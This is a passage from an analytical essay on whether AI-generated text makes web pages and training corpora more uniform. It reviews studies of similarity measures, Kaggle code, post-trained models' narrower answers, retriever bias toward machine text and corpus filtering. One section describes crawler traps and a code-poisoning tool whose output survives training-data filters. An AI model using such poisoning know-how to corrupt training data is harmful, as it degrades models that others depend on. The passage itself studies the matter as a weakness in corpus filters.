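To measure style, they listed every three-character sequence in the first 2,000 characters of each page. The similarity of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either. If one page has 300 sequences, another has 400 and they share 200, the score is 200 / 500, or 0.4. The correlation between this measure and the share of machine text was 0.24, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.17).

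This is a poor measure of style. It depends partly on subject, because pages about roofing share the letters of "roof". It also ignores how often a sequence occurs, so a page with ten em dashes can score the same as a page with one. The result is also too imprecise to show that style stayed the same. If the 33 months were independent, the 95 percent interval for the style correlation would run from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes the correlation that Dolezal and colleagues found for meaning.

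Their survey of American adults found the opposite pattern in people's beliefs. About 83 percent of respondents leaned towards agreeing that AI was replacing individual styles with a uniform voice, while 61 percent thought it was narrowing the range of ideas. People may notice features of style that three-character sequences don't capture, or they may remember the most obvious examples.

### How much similar pages change the whole

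The pages that Pangram classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted had an average similarity of 0.0701, compared with 0.0526 for the others. That is 33 percent higher, as Dolezal and colleagues report, but both scores are close to zero, so two AI pages picked at random are still almost unrelated in meaning.

The effect on the whole collection is smaller, because most pairs of pages are not pairs of AI pages. If 35 percent of pages are AI pages, the chance that two random pages both are is 0.35², or 12.25 percent. Another 42.25 percent of pairs consist of two human pages, and the remaining 45.5 percent have one of each. Dolezal and colleagues don't give the similarity of these mixed pairs. If they are as alike as two human pages, the average over all pairs is

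0.1225 × 0.0701 + 0.8775 × 0.0526 ≈ 0.0547

This is only about 4 percent higher than for human pages alone. The result depends heavily on the mixed pairs, as the table shows.

| Similarity of an AI page and a human page | Average over all pairs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0526, the same as two human pages | 0.0547 | +4% |
| 0.0614, halfway between human and AI pairs | 0.0587 | +12% |
| 0.0479, 9% below two human pages | 0.0526 | None |

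AI pages can be much more alike than human pages without making the whole collection more uniform, if they form a cluster at some distance from human writing. Any increase in uniformity is also smaller for the whole web than for new pages. If AI pages made up 24 percent of the web, and an AI page and a human page were on average as similar as two human pages, average similarity would rise by about 2 percent.

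Similarly, AI pages could make the web more varied in tone even though they are more alike in tone than human pages. Dolezal and colleagues found an average positive sentiment score of 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. If these scores are treated as the shares of cheerful pages, a web with 35 percent AI pages would be about 47 percent cheerful, which is closer to an even split than the 34 percent without AI pages.

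AI pages may also be more alike because of their subjects. If people use models mainly for marketing and advice, AI pages will resemble each other more than pages in a sample that also includes diaries, local news and club minutes. Human marketing pages might be just as alike. Comparing AI and human pages of the same kind on the same subject would separate the effect of the writer from that of the subject.

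### Two series that rise together

The share of machine text rose through most of the study period, so it will correlate with almost anything else that rose or fell steadily in that time. For example, the mix of sites that the Internet Archive discovers may have shifted, or more businesses may have moved online. Either change could make pages more alike even if nobody used a language model.

The p-value of 0.004 also ignores autocorrelation, as Coscia's comparison of weekly ratings did. A standard adjustment replaces the number of months, n, with

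n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

where a and b are the correlations of each series with its own value a month earlier. If a were 0.9 for the share of machine text and b were 0.5 for similarity, the 33 months would be worth only about 12 or 13 independent ones. A correlation of 0.47 would then have a p-value of about 0.11. The values of a and b are guesses, but they show how easily the result could lose its significance.

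Sampling noise would also make the 4 percent rise calculated above hard to see from month to month. That rise amounts to 0.002 over the entire period. For a large monthly sample, Dolezal and colleagues estimated average similarity from up to 10,000 random pairs. If the similarity of individual pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1, each monthly average has a random error of about 0.001. A clear upward trend might therefore mean that mixed pairs are unusually alike or that something besides AI was changing.

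Dolezal and colleagues report correlations without removing the trends. They could test whether similarity rises more than usual in months when the share of machine text also does. They could also track the similarity of human pages alone. If that rose too, the cause would have to be a change in the sample, undetected machine text, or people writing more like models.

### The number 42

Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, reports nearly the reverse for computer programs, which became more alike in syntax but not clearly in approach. The programs come from Kaggle, a website where people compete to make the best predictions from a dataset. Burtch collected 61,565 public programs from 285 contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and compared the entries within each contest.

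Burtch measured syntax by counting words and pairs of neighbouring words in the code, giving more weight to those that are rare in other programs, and measured approach with an embedding designed for finding code that does a given job. A test on artificial programs, which combined five methods with five variable-naming styles, confirmed that the two measures capture different things. The embedding placed programs with the same method close together, while the word counts did so for programs with the same naming style.

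Before ChatGPT, the average syntactic distance between contest entries was steady at about 0.78. Afterwards it fell by roughly 0.0017 a month, or 9 percent over three and a half years. Variable names and code for loading data or drawing charts converged most, while the choice of machine learning algorithm did not. Contestants who were active before ChatGPT showed the same pattern, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

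The evidence that approaches stayed diverse is mixed. Burtch's estimate of the change in trend for approaches was −0.0007 a month, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0021 to 0.0006, which includes a decline as fast as the one in syntax. Another measure, the number of independent directions in which entries vary, gives better evidence of diversity, because it fell clearly for syntax but was estimated to rise slightly for approach. However, entries were closer in both approach and syntax in contests where more of the code comments looked machine-written. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of such comments was associated with a decrease of 0.017 in syntactic distance and 0.009 in distance between approaches.

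The number 42 has spread through the programs like a meme. Many programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Almost any number works, but programmers have long favoured 42, after a joke in Douglas Adams' *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42 percent of the programs that set a seed used it. The share had been growing by 0.3 percentage points a month, and according to Burtch's regression it then grew by about 1.2 points a month. By May 2026 it was 91.9 percent.

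People copied the seed 42 from each other as a joke, models presumably learned it from their code, and programmers now accept it when a model fills it in. Other seeds became less common. That could happen without anyone preferring 42, as long as models usually chose it when programmers didn't specify a seed.

### Why the two studies differ

The web study found convergence in meaning without a significant change in style, while the Kaggle study found convergence in syntax without a clear change in approach. Dolezal and colleagues compared pages about any subject, so their measure of meaning largely reflects what the pages are about. Everyone in a Kaggle contest works on the same problem, so differences in the embeddings reflect how people tried to solve it. New websites could therefore be concentrating on fewer subjects while people who work on one subject keep using different methods.

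The measures of form also differ. Burtch's word counts give weight to distinctive vocabulary, whereas three-character sequences mostly reflect the common letter patterns of English. A measure closer to Burtch's might show convergence in the style of web pages too.

Incentives probably matter as well. A contestant who submits the same solution as everyone else won't win, but a roofer gains little from a website that differs from those of roofers in other towns. Burtch suggests that work becomes uniform in the parts that people leave to the model. A contestant chooses the algorithm and lets the model name the variables. A travel writer might likewise choose the town and let the model decide the guide's opening, contents and ending. Similarly, in the retraining experiments, human prompts kept the meaning of the output varied while its syntax narrowed.

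### When the model chooses the ideas

If the delegation explanation is right, ideas should also narrow when people leave them to the model. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight openly available families for solutions to climate change, using 64 versions of the question and collecting 50 answers to each. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with post-trained versions, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers that people approve of.

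Post-training made the suggestions less varied, especially in larger models. The large post-trained models had odds of mentioning renewable energy about 45 times those of the small base models. If a small base model mentioned it in 20 percent of answers, or odds of 1 to 4, odds 45 times as high would mean about 92 percent of answers. Alternative economic systems and social or political approaches became rarer. In answers about poverty and homelessness, universal basic income became more common and reform of landlordship became rarer.

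Some of this narrowing is reasonable, because many of the prompts asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution in one sentence, and a well-informed person asked the same question 50 times would also repeat themselves. Peter and colleagues compared the models with base models rather than with human writers, and they didn't look at published pages. Still, the study shows how a shift in topics can begin inside a model, before any page competes for readers.

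Models from different developers may also share these tendencies. According to Burtch, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found that one model's repeated answers are similar and that different models produce similar content. If so, text from five companies' models is less varied than we would expect from five companies, and the advantage that Hodel and West found in training several models together might shrink. Some differences remain, though. Peter and colleagues found that post-training made the open models less likely to mention nuclear energy, while a group of newer commercial and open models mentioned it much more often.

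Published work can vary more than the model answers behind it, because people can ask again, combine answers or rewrite them. The Kaggle contestants apparently did enough of this to keep their methods varied. People who publish slop in bulk do very little of this, so the similarity of raw model output probably matters more for slop than for AI-assisted writing in general.

### Thirty papers and ten citations

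In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), texts do compete for limited room. The researchers gave models 30 papers at a time, chosen at random from 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning. The models saw the titles and abstracts, with invented authors and no citation counts, and were asked to write a short review or position piece citing no more than ten of the papers.

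A writer with no preference among the papers would have given its 12 most-cited papers 15.6 percent of all its citations. The eleven models gave theirs between 23.3 and 30.2 percent. They largely favoured the same papers, and models from different companies agreed almost as much as models from the same company. Even the best combination of models kept more than half of the excess concentration. The preferences stayed almost the same after a model rewrote the abstracts in other words, so the content of the abstracts mattered more than their wording.

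Eight human experts showed no comparable shared preference. But one of them completed 41 of the 53 human tasks, so the results are weak evidence of how much specialists in general agree.

The models' preference became visible only when they were limited to ten citations. Without the limit, they cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no apparent preference. The limit made the papers compete for citations, much as memes compete under scarcity in Dawkins' account. But competing for a model's citations is different from competing with other web pages for readers.

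The researchers then repeated the task with eight of the models for a total of twelve rounds, adding the models' own papers to the pool after each round. By the last round, the original papers made up 8.3 percent of the pool but received 15.6 percent of the citations. When models were given an original paper, they cited it 63 percent of the time on average, up from 33 percent at the start.

An original paper did better as originals became rarer, which could happen without any change in the models' preferences. When all 30 papers on a list were originals, at least 20 had to go unchosen. In the last round, a list of 30 contained only two or three originals on average, and they competed mainly with machine-written papers, which the models were less likely to choose. This resembles negative frequency-dependent selection. Competition in this experiment partly protected human papers from being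 crowded out, although their total share of citations still fell.

Every list was random, so citations did not affect which papers the models were given next. If search engines or later models favoured cited papers, the shared preference could grow with each round. Alemohammad and colleagues left out that feedback to isolate the models' choices.

### Likeness without competition

None of these studies shows that competition among texts has made web pages more alike. The mixture calculation doesn't include competition. In it, average similarity rises just because pages that resemble each other are added, even if every human page stays online and keeps all its readers. Em dashes and the number 42 can also spread without competition, if many people accept what a few models usually produce.

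The evidence for a common source is also indirect, because the web studies don't record which model wrote a page or what the person asked for. Retiring a popular model would help separate some of the explanations. If its characteristic phrases vanished from new pages within weeks, most copies must have come straight from the model. The phrases would be replicating if they persisted in the work of people and of models trained on its pages.

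A test for competition would need to compare phrases or templates with different numbers of close rivals. Researchers could follow travel guides in several languages that use the same models to different extents, and check whether a template loses share when similar ones become common. They would also have to show that the template lost share because readers, publishers or search engines were selecting it less often, since a change in what the models generate could cause the same decline.

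## What readers, rankings and corpus builders let through

A web page can enter a training corpus without any votes, as long as a crawler finds it and the corpus builder's software keeps it. Coscia's findings apply to machine text only where a reader, search engine or filter marks a text down for resembling others, and most selection of machine text doesn't penalize resemblance.

### Search results

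For *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, the agency Graphite searched Google for 31,493 keywords in June 2025 and ran a detector on the English articles and lists in the first two pages of results. The detector classified about 14 percent of them as AI-generated, compared with 7 percent of those ranked first.

In a separate test, the detector flagged 4.2 percent of human text and missed 0.6 percent of AI text. If it made errors at the same rates here, the true share was

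(0.14 − 0.042) / (0.994 − 0.042) ≈ 0.10

and only about 3 percent for articles in first place.

These shares are far below the roughly 50 percent of new articles that Graphite classed as AI-generated, but Google also lists articles from before ChatGPT, so the AI share of all pages is a fairer comparison. Projecting the August 2026 estimate by Visokay and colleagues back at the growth rate they report gives about 14 or 15 percent for June 2025. The share was probably higher for English pages, though their estimate also counts pages that a model only edited. Google may therefore have shown less machine text than the web contained, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with new articles suggests.

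The order of the search results is better evidence. For keywords that returned both human and AI pages, Graphite picked one of each at random, and the human page tended to rank higher. The writing may not be the main reason, because AI text is most common on little-known sites, which would rank lower whoever wrote their pages. Comparing human and AI articles on the same site would remove that difference. The study also doesn't test whether a page ranked lower because many others resembled it.

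A low rank doesn't keep a page out of a crawl either, so ranking affects training data mainly through people's links and imitations.

### Music on Deezer

In music, the gap between what people upload and what people hear is much wider. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that the streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of streams, and up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be as low as 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams.

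Most listeners never get the chance to reject AI music, so its low share of streams doesn't show that they would. Deezer removes every AI track it detects from its recommendations and editorial playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low share. The two percentages also measure different things, since AI tracks make up half of new uploads, whereas streams cover the whole catalogue, including decades of older music. A fairer test would compare AI and human tracks that arrived on the same day.

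Listeners might not have rejected the tracks by ear. In a survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 97 percent failed to tell two AI songs from one human song. If passing meant labelling all three songs correctly, guessing each label at random would succeed 12.5 percent of the time. Only 3 percent passed, so many participants apparently had wrong ideas about what AI music sounds like.

In July 2026 Deezer announced it would also delete AI tracks that nobody had streamed for six months. An AI track on Deezer would then need an audience to survive, as a meme does, but web archives have no such rule.

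### Models as readers

Machine-written text may do better when a model selects what to show. Many search tools use a neural retriever, a network that finds the passages most relevant to a query. Several studies reported that retrievers rank model-written passages above human-written ones with much the same meaning, a tendency researchers call source bias. *Perplexity Trap* (2025) links this bias to perplexity, arguing that retrievers overrate predictable text. If so, they would favour common wording over rare wording.

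Later work found that the bias depends on how a retriever is trained. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, used two collections in which every human text had a model-written counterpart. Retrievers that had not been trained on examples of relevant passages showed no consistent preference for machine text. After training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries and passages, they consistently moved machine text up the rankings. Training on machine-written collections produced a pronounced bias.

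A retriever trained on MS MARCO, which predates ChatGPT, can learn to favour machine text without having seen any from a modern chatbot. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) proposes that some surface features happen to go with relevant passages in the training data, and the retriever learns to use them as a shortcut. If machine text has more of those features, it ranks higher. Different training data might therefore weaken the bias. These experiments test retrievers on research collections, and commercial search engines use many other signals, so the size of the effect on the web is unknown.

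A bias toward model-written prose, which Laurito and colleagues also found in language models, is different from competition among memes. A retriever that scores smooth writing higher will score the thousandth smooth travel guide as high as the first.

Chatbots that search the web can reuse machine-written text in new text without any retraining. Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content* describes how Graphite simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Graphite gave the models real web pages and asked questions such as which restaurant in San Francisco is best. It then turned their answers into articles and used those as sources in later rounds, and the models' recommendations became more alike.

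The simulation shows that such a loop can narrow a set of recommendations, though Graphite has a stake in the subject because it advises companies on how to appear in AI search. The simulation may also overstate how much real search narrows results. In mid-2025, Graphite found that only 18 percent of the articles ChatGPT and Perplexity cited were AI-generated. Their answers still drew mostly on human-written pages, which act like the outside data that stabilised the mathematical models.

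### A social network for agents

On Moltbook, models write the posts and vote on them. The site works much like Reddit but admits only AI agents, programs that let a language model act with little supervision. It opened in late January 2026, and its homepage soon listed over 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026).

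Almost all upvotes on Moltbook go to a small share of posts. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes, so the average post in that group had about 260 times as many upvotes as the average post outside it. Attention to agents was less concentrated. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

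The Twitter simulation by Weng and colleagues showed that popularity can become very unequal even if no post is more appealing than another, so unequal popularity alone is weak evidence of selection. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents through the site's first month, provides better evidence. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on each community's norms and enforced those norms on others. These rewards favour whatever is already common in a community, as Reddit users favoured titles that used their subreddit's vocabulary.

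*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also found many templates and duplicates in the posts. Some of this similarity may not come from votes, since agents that run on the same model are likely to write alike from the start, and their human owners may give them similar instructions.

On Reddit, repeated pictures got fewer votes because people recognised them. An agent that keeps no record of earlier posts can't recognise a repeat, so the penalty for repetition might be much weaker on Moltbook. Researchers could check this by comparing the votes for a post with the votes for later near-copies, as Lakkaraju and colleagues did with pictures.

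### From votes to classifiers

Reddit users' votes directly decided which pages entered WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2 (2019). OpenAI kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma, Reddit's measure of votes. This was a low bar, and people could vote for a post without reading the linked page. It probably favoured familiar sites, since Coscia and Vandeweerdt found that links to well-connected sites were more likely to get a first upvote.

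Pages linked from Reddit can't supply the trillions of tokens that later corpora contain. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*, builders turned to Common Crawl and kept pages similar to a collection they considered high-quality. Some used Reddit upvotes to choose that collection. For those builders, votes determine which pages count as good, and software keeps similar pages whether or not anyone has voted for them.

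### One corpus, step by step

DCLM-Baseline is an open corpus of English text from Common Crawl, and its construction shows how each step treats common and rare text. Its crawls end in 2022, so it contains almost no text from ChatGPT, but developers have used its filter on other data.

Selection begins before the crawl, because site owners can block crawlers. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) warns that uneven blocking may skew training data towards low-quality or polarised content. Someone who publishes slop in the hope that chatbots will repeat it has no reason to block crawlers.

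The builders then clean up the pages with simple rules, including a filter for repetition. Only 13 percent of the original data is left after this stage, according to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026). A repetition filter examines one document at a time, so it removes a travel guide that repeats itself but keeps a thousand guides with the same outline if none of them does. Rules based on a text's length or layout tend to remove unusual formats, however rare they are.

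The next step, removing duplicates, is the only one that directly penalises a text for resembling others. *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus that follows similar early steps, started with 184.9 billion documents from twelve years of crawls and kept 41.4 billion, or 22.4 percent, after removing exact copies. Each surviving text had occurred about 4.5 times on average, though many of the copies were probably the same page from different crawls. Removing blacklisted sites left 94.5 percent of the remaining documents.

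Suppose a pool has 100 travel guides, 60 that follow one template, 30 a second and 10 a third. If 40 of the first group are copies of one page, removing duplicates leaves 21, 30 and 10 guides, and the sum of squared shares falls from 0.46 to 0.39. If a model has reworded each of the 40 copies, a filter for exact copies removes none, and the sum stays at 0.46. Filters for near-copies catch small changes, but two guides can share an outline and a tone without sharing many sentences. Deduplication therefore resembles Coscia's penalty for similarity, but only for copies similar enough for the software to detect.

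The last step is a quality classifier. Together, deduplication and the classifier remove about 84 percent of what the simple rules let through, leaving 2.1 percent of the original data. The builders used fastText, a fast program that classifies a text by its words and short phrases. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), the classifier's good training examples were synthetic instructions and answers from OpenHermes 2.5, and questions with their top-scoring answers from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit for simple explanations. The bad examples were random web pages.

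Reddit's votes thus still matter, but the penalty for repetition is gone. The classifier gives the tenth copy of an explanation the same score as the first, while a reader seeing it for the tenth time may vote it down. Its standard for good writing also came partly from language models, so pages that read like a chatbot's answers may score well.

### How much a classifier can favour one style

*Gaperon* (2025) describes a test of whether classifiers favour material in the style of AI benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to compare models. The researchers mixed 35 benchmark documents into 99,965 documents from FineWeb and scored them all with four classifiers. The DCLM classifier ranked a benchmark sample highly enough that it would survive if a builder kept only the top 5 percent, and its share of the corpus would then be 20 times as large (1/0.05).

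The same arithmetic applies to a style. If simple explanations make up 1 percent of a pool, and 25 percent of them survive a filter that keeps 5 percent of all text, their new share is

0.01 × 0.25 / 0.05 = 0.05

or 5 percent. This could make the corpus more varied at first, because simple explanations are rare on a web full of shop pages and listings. Repeated selection for one style would eventually have the opposite effect, as it did when people preferred the rarest travel guide template.

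Builders may not push their corpora as far towards the chosen high-quality examples as this suggests. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* found that classifier filtering improved models' scores on later tasks but did not necessarily make them better at predicting those examples. Its explanation is that such filters help mainly by removing bad text.

How strictly developers should filter is also in dispute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests whether standard filtered corpora give a lower loss than unfiltered Common Crawl, and concludes that training is surprisingly resilient to poor data. If developers responded by filtering less, more slop would reach their models, along with more of the unusual human writing that filters discard.

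Some builders now ask a language model to find the faults in a corpus. In *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026), the model's instructions describe good text as natural, informative and "diverse in style and complexity". But a model that examines samples for faults may not notice that a million acceptable pages have the same opening, because it would have to compare the pages with one another.

### Machine text in filtered corpora

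Machine text gets through the filters. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a detector on FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, two filtered corpora that extend past 2022. The estimated probability that a text was AI-generated was flat until the release of ChatGPT and then rose sharply. Four phrases typical of language models, including "rich tapestry", followed the same pattern.

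FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb filtered for educational text. The average educational score of its documents hardly changed over the years, even as machine text became more common. Machine text may therefore score about as well as human text, but the average covers only documents that passed the filter, so it can't show how many machine-written pages failed. Running one detector on the same crawl before and after filtering would show whether the filter lowers or raises the share of machine text.

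Thomas and colleagues also measured how the text itself changed, adding DCLM-Baseline as a third corpus. In all three, documents became longer and easier to compress from 2013 onwards. Compression programs save space by storing repeated material only once, so the documents may have become more repetitive. But longer documents also tend to compress better, and the trend began long before ChatGPT.

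Their results for meaning are more directly relevant to homogenisation. The average embedding of each year's documents moved steadily away from the 2013 average. Thomas and colleagues attribute this mainly to a change in location rather than density, meaning that the collection shifted to different subjects or styles without its documents becoming much more similar to one another. Some of the movement came from the crawler, because Common Crawl began to cover many more sites in 2017 and the subject mix of all three corpora changed sharply. Most of the data comes from before 2022, so the analysis reveals little about the effect of machine text, but it shows no sign that filtered web text was steadily converging in meaning.

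#### Nonsense that passes for English

Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of nonsense pages, provides an unusually clear test of the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from one such maze. The two crawls it examined had captured 36 of the maze's pages, and one of these had reached FineWeb. With so few pages, the true survival rate could plausibly be anything up to about 15 percent.

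The surviving page contained the sort of text that Riis's n-gram agents produce, in which short stretches resemble English but the sentences mean nothing. FineWeb's language filter correctly classified the page as English, with 98.5 percent confidence. The study also tested computer code from Poison Fountain, another tool that supplies bad training data. Of this code, 93.6 percent survived a reconstruction of the pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, although an audit found defects in 66.5 percent of the samples checked.

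Competent machine text is harder to catch than nonsense. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), such text keeps a broad vocabulary but has fewer of the rarest items, and independent scoring programs agree unusually closely about it. A filter that looks for a small vocabulary or broken grammar would miss it. A corpus could therefore lose rare forms even if each document in it looked normal.

#### Whether variety helps a text survive

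Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, found that variety can help machine text pass. They had 35 models write comments on YouTube videos and compared these with human comments from 2018 and 2019. Human comments were the most varied and those from a single model the least, and changing the model's sampling settings hardly helped. In small sets, comments from several models were about as varied as people's, but they lost variety faster as the sets grew.

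The researchers then combined the comments into longer documents and passed them through filters like those for training data, including two kinds of deduplication. Human comments survived best, together with comments from several models that each had a particular subject or attitude to write about. Tripto and colleagues conclude that diversity helps text survive. This is the closest finding in corpus building to Coscia's result that memes do badly if they resemble others. However, the researchers took the subjects and attitudes from the human comments, so the models' variety depended on human writing.

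Their quality classifier put most machine-written comments in the middle tier, while human ones were more spread out. A filter that removed only the bottom tier would therefore probably discard more human comments than machine ones. As with Reddit scores, whether such a filter favours unusual writing depends on how high the cutoff is.

### Rewriting on purpose

Corpus builders add some machine text themselves by having a model rewrite web pages, for example as clear explanations or as questions and answers. Nemotron-CC has 1.9 trillion tokens of this synthetic text and 4.4 trillion from web pages, so models wrote about 30 percent of it. Thomas and colleagues left out the synthetic text, so their rising estimates come only from text that was already on the web.

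Rewriting can partly undo deduplication. If a builder removes 99 copies of a travel guide and then has a model write four new versions of the one that remains, the corpus contains the same information five times, four of them in the model's style, and a filter for exact copies won't remove any of them. How much the corpus varies in meaning depends on which pages the builder chooses to rewrite, much as human prompts kept meaning varied in the retraining experiments. Variation in wording and syntax depends more on the model.

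Hugging Face, the company behind FineWeb, argues that this need not harm models. It cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which a mixture with about 30 percent rephrased text made training 5 to 10 times faster, with no sign of degradation. It also reports no degradation from the AI text already in FineWeb. Its explanation is that a model collapses only when it learns from its own output in a closed loop and receives no new data. These results are good evidence about performance, but a model can get better at answering test questions while its writing becomes less varied.

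A corpus builder's choice of which pages to rewrite is a powerful form of selection. One decision can multiply each of millions of pages fivefold, even if nobody has read or linked to them.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" shows how a copied unit can pass from paper to machine and perhaps back again. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers that the journal Bacteriological Reviews printed in columns in the 1950s. When someone later digitised them, the software joined "vegetative" from one column to "electron" from the next.

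The phrase then appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably for a different reason. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a real technique. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist commented on the phrase on PubPeer, a forum about published research, in November 2022. A software engineer, Alexander Magazinov, then found several more papers containing it, most with authors from Iran. ChatGPT came out at the end of that month, so few of these papers can have got the phrase from it. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

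Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one version of GPT-3.5, the phrase was about 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely continuation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 also repeated the error. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and identified Common Crawl as the phrase's most likely route into the models.

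GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had shared, and their votes may have kept the phrase out. But GPT-2 is also a much smaller model with less training data, so it might not have learned the phrase even if it had been there. The test also began with words from the original papers. A model that continues them with the original mistake may have memorized that text, which doesn't show that it would use the phrase in a new paper about microscopes.

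Shared mistakes are usually good evidence of copying, but this one seems to have arisen twice. Some of the 22 papers may have copied it from earlier papers, some may repeat the Farsi slip, and others may have got it from a model. Only the papers that got it from a model would complete the loop from web text to model and back to published text, and the count does not distinguish them from the rest.

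The phrase survived because nobody corrected it; it did not need to appeal to anyone. Publicity has since produced more copies. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for the phrase would also remove articles that explain why it is wrong. The phrase is a poor example of homogenisation, though, because a new piece of nonsense makes text slightly more varied.

### What developers do not disclose

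Most of this evidence comes from corpora whose builders published their methods. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that developers usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private, including many developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A few projects, such as OLMo, also release the data. Snoswell and colleagues add that OpenAI and many other companies refuse to give precise details, and that copyright claims have obstructed attempts to reconstruct some datasets.

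Outsiders therefore can't check how much of the web's AI text the leading laboratories remove, or how closely two pages must match before one is dropped. They also don't know how much text the laboratories' own models rewrite, or how often training repeats documents that a classifier scores highly. Each of these choices could matter more than a small change in the diversity of the raw web. Hugging Face may be right that developers avoid closed loops, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it for the strongest models.

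A developer could answer much of this without releasing any text by running a random sample of crawled pages through its filters. For each filter, it could publish the share of human and AI pages that survived and the average similarity of the pages before and after filtering. Repeating this for every new corpus would show whether the filters counteract a loss of variety on the web or add to it.
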